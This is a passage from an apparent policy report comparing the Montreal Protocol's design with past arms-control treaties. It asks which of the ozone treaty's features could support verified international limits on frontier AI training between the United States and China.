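1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. It turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal what the data says.
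3. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it and tells the inspectors only whether it complies.

If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator a copy of everything the device sent to the inspectors. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with.

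The device could raise the upper of Coe and Vaynman's two thresholds without weakening inspections. It is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it very hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk, and the device would not help with data centres that inspectors had not found.

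Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would combine six kinds of checking so that a cheat had to defeat all of them:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Whistleblower channels and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on employees being willing to expose their own government and on liars being caught. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, interception devices and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them, though they think the remaining problems can be solved. That seems plausible for known data centres, where inspectors can install several independent checks and switch off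 any chips they cannot monitor. For hidden data centres, inspectors would depend mainly on spies and informants.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

No verification system will catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

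Daley expects the same argument over AI and thinks it could become self-reinforcing. A government that fears spying will restrict inspectors' access. Its rival will then be less sure that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement will demand stricter inspections, which will increase the fear of spying. Better AI could make this worse by helping inspectors uncover secrets as well as detect violations.

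Opponents can also demand strict checks in the hope of preventing a treaty, as Benedick suspected some American officials of doing in 1987. The demand was easy to resist then because the ozone treaty could work without inspections. An official who demanded them for an AI treaty would have a much better argument, and it would be harder to tell whether the official wanted good inspections or no treaty.

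Daley suggests that engineers from both countries test monitoring devices together before negotiators take fixed positions. They could measure how large a secret run each method would detect, how soon, and what else it would reveal. Scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, but that took two decades. The AI tests would have to be much quicker, and political leaders would still have to decide what risk to accept. A president who wanted a treaty could tolerate a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips under a high cap, while another could cite the same cluster as proof that China would cheat.

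## Past limits on militarily valuable technologies

Governments have occasionally agreed to limit weapons they thought useful, including weapons they had already built in large numbers. Four such treaties are most relevant to AI. Those on intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons worked well for decades. The biological weapons treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union at all, and the nuclear weapons treaty let the strongest states keep weapons that everyone else had to give up.

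### How rare agreed limits are

Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify. That is roughly three every four years, only somewhat more often than countries have gone to war with each other. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so voluntary limits on what rivals may build are rarer. The count does not show how often governments wanted a limit and failed to get one.

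Vaynman and Volpe come closer to providing a success rate. They studied 24 technologies but counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed character over time. Five cases fell into their "dead zone" for agreements: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, spacecraft since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention.

American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that destroy satellites, and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could expose too much about other American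 systems. AI that finds software flaws raises the same problem, because it can be used to fix software or to attack it.

CNAS compared attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties and found that many of the successes involved weapons that were not very effective. It warns against treating this as a rule, because states have also restricted some effective weapons.

### Biological weapons

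The United States gave up biological weapons before anyone else had agreed to do so. In April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended an immediate review of American chemical and biological programmes. According to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he also wanted officials to stop using a single label that lumped chemical warfare together with biological research. In November President Nixon renounced biological weapons, restricted research to defence and backed the aims of a British draft treaty.

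Nixon gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A ban would also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and gave members nine months after it took effect to destroy their stocks. It did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

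The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

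In February 1987 Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which concluded that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive biological programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, as American officials had suspected for years. It also repeated an accusation of Soviet involvement in toxin attacks in Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan, although a year of further study had not confirmed any new ones. Independent scientists traced much of the supposed toxin to bee droppings. American intelligence was right about the programme but probably wrong about the attacks, and a treaty with inspectors might have helped to settle both questions.

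Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over adding inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and research on defence against biological attack. These disputes were harder to settle because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Like the ozone treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention relies on states to report their own compliance and holds regular review meetings, but it has no trade penalties for states that haven't joined and began without standing expert panels. The United States could accept self-reporting because nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack.

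The American and Chinese governments both consider advanced AI valuable, and a country that gave it up would have no other technology to replace it. But AI development should be easier to inspect than biological weapons work, which can fit in an ordinary laboratory.

### Intermediate-range missiles

US President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had met his advisers to settle the remaining issues on 10 September, six days before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The first item on the advisers' list was how to check compliance.

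Both sides had thought these missiles worth a serious confrontation. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with several warheads, against Western Europe. Goodby, a former American arms negotiator, recounts in *The Odd Couple and the End of an Era* that the United States proposed scrapping the whole class of missiles in 1981. Alexander Haig, then Secretary of State, had advised against this because he wanted NATO to deploy some missiles of its own in Europe. NATO countries began to accept new American missiles in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks. According to Goodby, Gorbachev later agreed to scrap the missiles because he wanted to end a military confrontation that was holding back the Soviet economy.

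Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The numbers alone gave the Soviet Union reason to refuse, but the treaty also removed a threat that the United States did not face, because the American missiles could hit Soviet territory while the Soviet SS-20 could not reach the American mainland. Both countries also kept their long-range missiles and those on submarines and aircraft, so they could still hit most of the same targets.

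Agreement on inspections took longer. Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States first demanded access to any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. They then proposed continuous monitoring at a single Soviet missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

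Officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and they had little trust in it. In a directive ten months earlier, Reagan had accused the Soviet Union of breaking several agreements and called effective verification indispensable. This distrust made the treaty's inspections stricter but did not prevent an agreement. Vaynman thinks uncertainty about where each country's politics were heading probably helped, because it gave each side a reason to try a closely monitored agreement with an old enemy.

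Both countries had destroyed all their banned missiles by 1991, and inspections ended on schedule ten years later. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it. President Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019, citing Russian violations and suggesting that any such treaty should cover China. China had never joined, so it could build these missiles without limit.

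The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles on a timetable, as the ozone treaty did with chemicals after it was amended. But two gaps eventually weakened the INF Treaty. It did not restrict trade with non-members, and its parties could not tighten it by vote when technology or the set of rivals changed.

A treaty on AI could copy the factory inspections of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, since a few plants make nearly all advanced chips. Requiring destruction, as the INF Treaty did for missiles, would be much less useful for AI, because a laboratory could delete a model and keep a copy. The United States and the Soviet Union also didn't have to close a civilian industry to comply, because the missiles had no civilian market.

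### Chemical weapons

Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian and American. Inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these weapons had been destroyed, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The United States and Russia have not agreed in any other treaty to give up an entire kind of weapon that both had stockpiled on such a scale.

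Chemical weapons still have some military value. CNAS points out that the mere threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder to breathe, see and shoot. But an enemy with gas can impose the same burden, so two well-equipped armies mostly slow each other down. The great powers also had nuclear weapons to fall back on. Even so, the United States at first wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. It dropped this condition in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s had shown how far the weapons could spread.

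The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Each member may hold at most a tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Since 2000 members have been forbidden to trade them with countries outside the treaty.
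- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Members may sell them to outsiders only with a guarantee about their use.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies declare the chemicals they make above certain amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit their plants. Chemical companies helped design and test these inspections and pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997, partly because its trade limits would have cost them sales if the United States had stayed out.

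Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent called Novichok. The treaty allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

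Of the four treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the most similar to the ozone treaty. It lists the chemicals it controls, sets deadlines, has scientific advisers, limits trade with non-members, and gained the support of industry. Members can also update the lists without negotiating a new treaty. They added the Novichok agents in 2019, with Russia's consent, the year after the Salisbury poisoning.

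AI companies would be much harder to win over than chemical companies were. Nerve agents have almost no civilian market, so chemical companies lost little from a ban beyond the cost of paperwork and inspections. Makers of CFCs had more to lose but could sell substitutes. A cap on frontier AI would restrict the product its developers' businesses depend on. Listing what a treaty restricts would also be harder for AI. A nerve agent has a fixed formula, but the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls as methods improve.

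### Nuclear weapons

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear weapons, the most valuable weapons, but did not require the countries that had them to give them up. It recognises five nuclear powers, which had all tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

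The United States and the Soviet Union could lead this effort together, despite their rivalry, because each wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building them were allies that the United States had promised to defend. Others bargained for concessions before they joined, and some scholars think the superpowers coerced the reluctant ones.

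Checking compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was difficult because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The treaty lets members run such plants if they accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. The inspectors could learn little about West Germany's armed forces, since nuclear plants are usually kept apart from other facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, and the agency drew up stronger rules that gave them wider access.

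President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. American pressure and alliances partly explain the low number, but the treaty also gave each country a way to see that its neighbours were holding back. It did much less to restrain the nuclear powers, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986.

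Both the ozone treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty give different groups of countries different duties, and both offer technology to countries that might not otherwise join. But the ozone treaty required the richest countries to cut ozone-depleting chemicals first and gave poorer ones longer to comply, whereas the nuclear treaty set no date for its nuclear-armed members to disarm.

The United States and China might want a similar bargain for AI, in which they keep the most capable systems and deny others the chips to build them. That could reduce the danger from smaller states or terrorists, but it would not affect the race between the two leaders. It would also be harder to enforce than the nuclear bargain because, as McNamara notes, governments closely guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI and much of it is fairly easy to copy. American allies gave up the bomb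 partly because American bombs protected them, but it is not obvious what would compensate a country for giving up economic growth from AI.

### What made limits acceptable

The treaties differ widely in how much of the ozone template they contain:

| Part of the ozone template | Biological | Intermediate-range missiles | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for cuts | Nine months | Three years | Ten years, with extensions | None for the five nuclear powers |
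| Trade limits on outsiders | None specific to outsiders | None | Yes, on listed chemicals | Nuclear exports require inspections |
| Scientific or technical body | None at first | A joint commission on compliance | Scientific advisers and inspectors | International inspectors |
| Limits that members can update | No list, but the ban covers new agents | No | Yes, by changing the lists | No |
| Help for other members | A promise to cooperate | None | Help against chemical attack | Civilian nuclear technology |
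| Exemptions | Defensive research | None for banned missiles | Small amounts for protection and research | Five states keep their weapons |

Treaties that more closely resembled the ozone treaty did not always work better. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had little in common with it but still eliminated every missile it covered, because it had good inspections and only two main parties.

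Military value did not prevent any of these agreements, but in each case something offset it. The United States doubted that biological weapons were much use, and both superpowers came to think the same of gas. Inspectors could watch a missile factory without learning much else. The nuclear powers kept their bombs. To a lesser extent, this also applied to the missile treaty, since both sides kept other weapons that could do a similar job.

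These conditions made agreement easier but did not guarantee that it would last. The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though the United States doubted their value, so a limit can be relied on only if both rivals doubt the weapon's value or compliance can be inspected. Four treaties are also a small sample, and they include no cases where governments failed to agree.

In 1922 the leading naval powers limited their battleships, although everyone considered them useful. Battleships took years to build, and spies and reporters could see them under construction, so the powers needed no inspectors. The strongest navies also kept the largest fleets. The limits held until the mid-1930s. Talks on aircraft and armies in the same period failed. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its defences were.

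AI does not meet the condition of doubtful military value, and each new success in hacking or drone warfare makes it less likely to. It might meet the inspection condition for large, known data centres. Whether the leaders could keep what they have would depend on where governments set the limit. A cap at the level of today's largest training runs would let American and Chinese laboratories keep every existing model. But both countries would have to give up the gains they expect from the next model, and those gains are why they are racing to build it.

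## Which parts of the ozone treaty could work between military rivals

The parts of the ozone treaty relied on different conditions, and only some required the chemicals to be militarily unimportant. Premise 6, that the ozone template does not work for arms control, is therefore too broad. The Chemical Weapons Convention already applies several of the same parts to nerve agents. An exemption for the armed forces looks like the easiest part to copy, but it would probably do the most damage to a limit on frontier AI.

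### Trade measures against outsiders

Governments can restrict trade with countries outside a treaty whether or not the goods have military uses. World trade rules make this easier for military goods, because they allow restrictions that protect a government's essential security. These restrictions need a supplier that outsiders cannot easily replace. Chemical companies in many countries could have made CFCs, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a country cut off from them would fall behind even if it never joined.

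The United States and China would be the hardest countries to pressure with trade measures. American chip controls already apply to China, so treaty members would have little left to threaten it with, although they could offer to lift the controls if it joined. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to restrict trade with the country that designs most AI chips and protects many of those members militarily. Trade measures could stop third countries from hosting laboratories that wanted to avoid the treaty's limits, but they probably could not force the United States or China to join.

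### A threshold for taking effect

The ozone treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. This suits rivals because no country has to restrain itself while its main competitors carry on. For AI, however, a threshold of two-thirds of the world's computing power might be reached without China. A better rule would require ratification by both the United States and China, or by every country above a certain share of computing power, as the American delegation proposed for CFC producers in September 1987.

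The risk is that one of the required countries never ratifies. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries to ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so the treaty has never taken effect. It may still have had some influence, since only North Korea tested nuclear weapons between 2000 and 2025.

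### Expert assessment

Experts can assess a dangerous technology for rival governments if enough of the evidence is public. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The United Nations has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers only non-military uses.

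Even a civilian panel can cause a political dispute. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia proposed the draft, which supports the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI (Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). The vote shows disagreement about the UN's role, which is a different problem from military secrecy.

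Secrecy would matter more if the panel had to recommend a limit on training. The panel could study released models, but the most capable ones might still be inside laboratories, and tests of their hacking ability would interest foreign armed forces. National institutes could run those tests and share only their conclusions, but each government would then have to trust its rival's institute. The ozone modellers did not have to trust each other in this way because they could run the same scenarios themselves.

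### Limits that members can change

The ozone treaty lets members tighten limits by vote, but its original rules protected the largest producers. Under the 1987 text, a binding change needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. The United States and the European Community together accounted for more than half of world consumption, so nobody could outvote them if they voted together. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries.

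The United States and China would probably not let other countries vote to restrict their most valuable military technology. An AI treaty could require both to approve every change. That would still save time, because members would not have to ratify each new limit. According to the Ozone Secretariat's handbook, faster cuts agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect for every member ten months later without ratification, whereas the 1990 amendment took more than two years and bound only the countries that ratified it.

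The ozone treaty's procedure for changing its limits may be too slow for AI. It requires six months' notice before a vote and normally another six months before the change takes effect. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as it once did for image recognition, it falls by a factor of about 2.5 over those 12 months. An AI treaty would probably need a cap on computing that fell automatically unless both leading countries agreed to stop the reduction.

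The ozone treaty's rule on transferring production allowances would work badly between military rivals. It lets a country give part of its allowance to another, as long as their combined output stays within their combined limits. Companies can then close inefficient factories without increasing the harm to the ozone layer. But if Britain gave its computing allowance to the United States under an AI treaty, China would face a stronger rival even though the total had not changed.

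### Later deadlines and funding

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. Richer countries could also make some extra CFCs and halons to supply them. These concessions allowed some additional damage to the ozone layer, but they did not give any country a military lead.

The ozone treaty gave developing countries, including China, ten extra years to meet its limits. Giving China the same delay in an AI treaty would defeat the treaty's purpose, and American officials would never accept it. A delay for countries with very little computing power would be safer, provided that it ended once a country's total computing power passed a fixed level. Otherwise a company could move its largest training runs to a country whose limits had not yet started.

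The ozone treaty's funding for poor countries would be easier to adapt to AI. An AI treaty could offer them models and computing power for uses below the cap, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology. The United States and China already compete to supply other countries with AI, so they might argue over who ran the fund. But poor countries would still benefit, and neither the United States nor China would have to reveal military secrets.

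### The defence exemption

Existing AI laws exclude military uses. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

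The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside its work, so neither body's exclusion of military AI depends on a finding that it is safe. Their AI laws deal mainly with matters such as product safety and human rights, and negotiators who copied the exclusion into a treaty on frontier AI would be using it for a very different purpose.

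The armed forces could keep their halon without endangering the ozone layer because the damage depended on total emissions. The ozone layer is recovering even though they still hold at least a tenth of the world's halon 1301. A defence ministry could break a cap on AI training with a far smaller share of the world's AI chips. With 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the frontier total, it could exceed even the highest proposed cap in under a year.

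A model exempted for military use could also be the most dangerous one. A defence ministry might train it to break into networks, with fewer outsiders checking its behaviour. If people lost control of it, its military status would not make it less dangerous. And a rival that feared American hacking would gain little from a treaty that restricted American companies but exempted the Pentagon.

Companies would have a reason to seek the military exemption too. A contract with a defence ministry could turn a forbidden training run into a permitted one, and the finished model might still be able to write business software. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this, because it covers systems that are also sold for civilian use. But a rule that applies at the point of sale is too late to enforce a cap on training, because the dangerous model already exists by then.

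Civilian rules could still help, partly because the Pentagon wants its forces to use the newest commercial models. If a civilian law makes a company test its model and fix a fault, the armed forces may get the safer version as well. Inspectors would also gain experience, companies would get used to reporting accidents, and governments could later extend the rules that had worked.

This is a good argument for rules on testing and reporting, which cost a developer little compared with the value of a model, but a much weaker one for a strict cap. If a cap stopped companies from building the models that a defence ministry wanted, the ministry would have a strong reason to build them itself or pay a company to do so under the exemption. The exemption would matter most when the civilian limit was strict enough to slow the race.

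Negotiators could write a narrower exemption modeled on the ozone treaty, which limited production but not use. They could cap new training for everyone, including the armed forces, and allow continued use of existing models. The small models that guide drones would probably fall below even the lowest proposed cap, so most battlefield AI could continue. Inspectors would not have to determine a model's purpose.

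Armed forces would find similar rules for AI harder to accept than the halon rules. Military demand for halon tended to fall because new vehicles needed less of it, but demand for new AI models would probably rise as opponents repaired the software flaws that older models could exploit. Existing models would also remain a threat, because an army can copy them without using them up and run more copies whenever it gets more chips.

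If governments insisted on training some AI models for military use, a fixed allowance would be safer than an exemption by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a one-tonne allowance, and an AI treaty could similarly allow each side a declared cluster of 1,000 chips for defensive research. A cluster that size would take decades to reach the highest proposed cap, although it could reach the lowest in a month. A fixed allowance would also work better than the ozone treaty's essential-use procedure, which would require a defence ministry to explain its needs to foreign experts.

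### What talks on military AI have produced

By late 2026, multilateral talks had produced no binding limit on military AI. The most developed talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that already bans blinding lasers.

On 21 November 2026, members of a UN arms conference agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had sought negotiations on a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia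 argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

The UN talks operate by consensus, so any member can block a result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome. It adds that weapons able to choose their own targets have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. If drafting takes two more years, armies could come to depend on such weapons before governments set limits.

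The UN General Assembly can act without consensus, and 163 states have supported a resolution there on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. The UN has also opened a wider discussion of military AI. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new forum, and *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports a further initiative, announced in October. Neither the forum nor the initiative has yet produced limits on military AI.

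A separate series of government summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the United States and China. Both countries endorsed a non-binding call to action at The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the next document, in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration in A Coruña, Spain, which the United States and China both declined to join.

The UN's scientific panel covers civilian AI, and the weapons talks cover machines that attack targets. Neither clearly covers a general-purpose frontier model that a company trains and an intelligence agency uses for hacking.

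### Starting without a willing leader

Britain is trying to start an agreement that the American government has not asked for. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what the compact would cover. People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

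The announcement does not mention military AI or a cap on capability. In that respect the compact would resemble the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The convention still gave governments a framework they could quickly build on when the evidence of damage grew stronger.

The proposal has some practical substance because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and a government can adopt a good test without waiting for the United States or China.

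But Britain has reversed the order of events that helped the ozone treaty. In 1987 American companies faced the prospect of strict domestic rules, so they had a reason to want a treaty that bound their competitors too. Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Companies therefore face less pressure from Britain to support the compact.

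Chatham House researchers differ in emphasis on how much countries such as Britain can do. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers (influential countries outside the top two) increasingly see a need to work together and that Britain should help them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China to take part. These views are compatible if middle powers prepare an agreement that the United States and China join later.

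Middle powers have pushed for treaties before without waiting for the great powers. Canada and the Nordic countries pressed for controls on CFCs before the United States joined them in 1983. Canada also led the talks that produced the 1997 landmine treaty, after states moved them out of the weapons convention, where decisions required consensus. The landmine treaty took effect without the United States, Russia or China, and none of them has joined since. Several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared an invasion.

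Middle powers have some bargaining power over AI. Every advanced chip factory needs machines from the Dutch company ASML, and AI companies want access to the European Union's large market. Together, middle powers could require safety tests for any model sold to their citizens, which would influence the commercial models that armed forces also buy. But this would not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training a more dangerous model for use at home. Countries that rely on American protection would also be reluctant to withhold chipmaking machines from the United States.

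A group of middle powers could also worsen the divide it was meant to reduce. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign-policy think tank, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split AI standards. Britain would lower that risk by inviting Chinese experts to help write the tests from the start, though American officials might object.

In March, Chatham House (2026) was more pessimistic, judging coordination close to impossible under present conditions. It advised governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and work out how to cooperate afterwards. Burnham has already said that the speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department suggested the attackers had used AI tools. A worse attack could make governments more willing to accept limits, or make them rush to build better cyber weapons. Middle powers can make the first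 response more likely by having tests, inspection methods and a draft treaty ready. A cap on frontier AI would still need American and Chinese consent.

### The template part by part

Premise 6 is too broad, because most of the template could work between rivals if negotiators changed its terms:

| Part of the ozone template | What it relied on in 1987 | Whether that holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | Outsiders needed members' goods and markets | Yes for most countries, but they would put little new pressure on the two leaders |
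| Threshold for taking effect | The main producers were willing to ratify | Not yet, since neither leader has offered to accept a cap |
| Expert assessment | Scientists could share and repeat each other's work | For public evidence, but not for secret models |
| Limits changed by vote | Large producers could accept being outvoted on details | Only if both leaders must approve changes |
| Later deadlines and funding | Extra time gave poorer countries no military lead | Funding could work, but delays would need a strict ceiling |
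| Defence exemption | Military use was limited and did not threaten rivals | No, unless the exemption leaves the cap on training intact |
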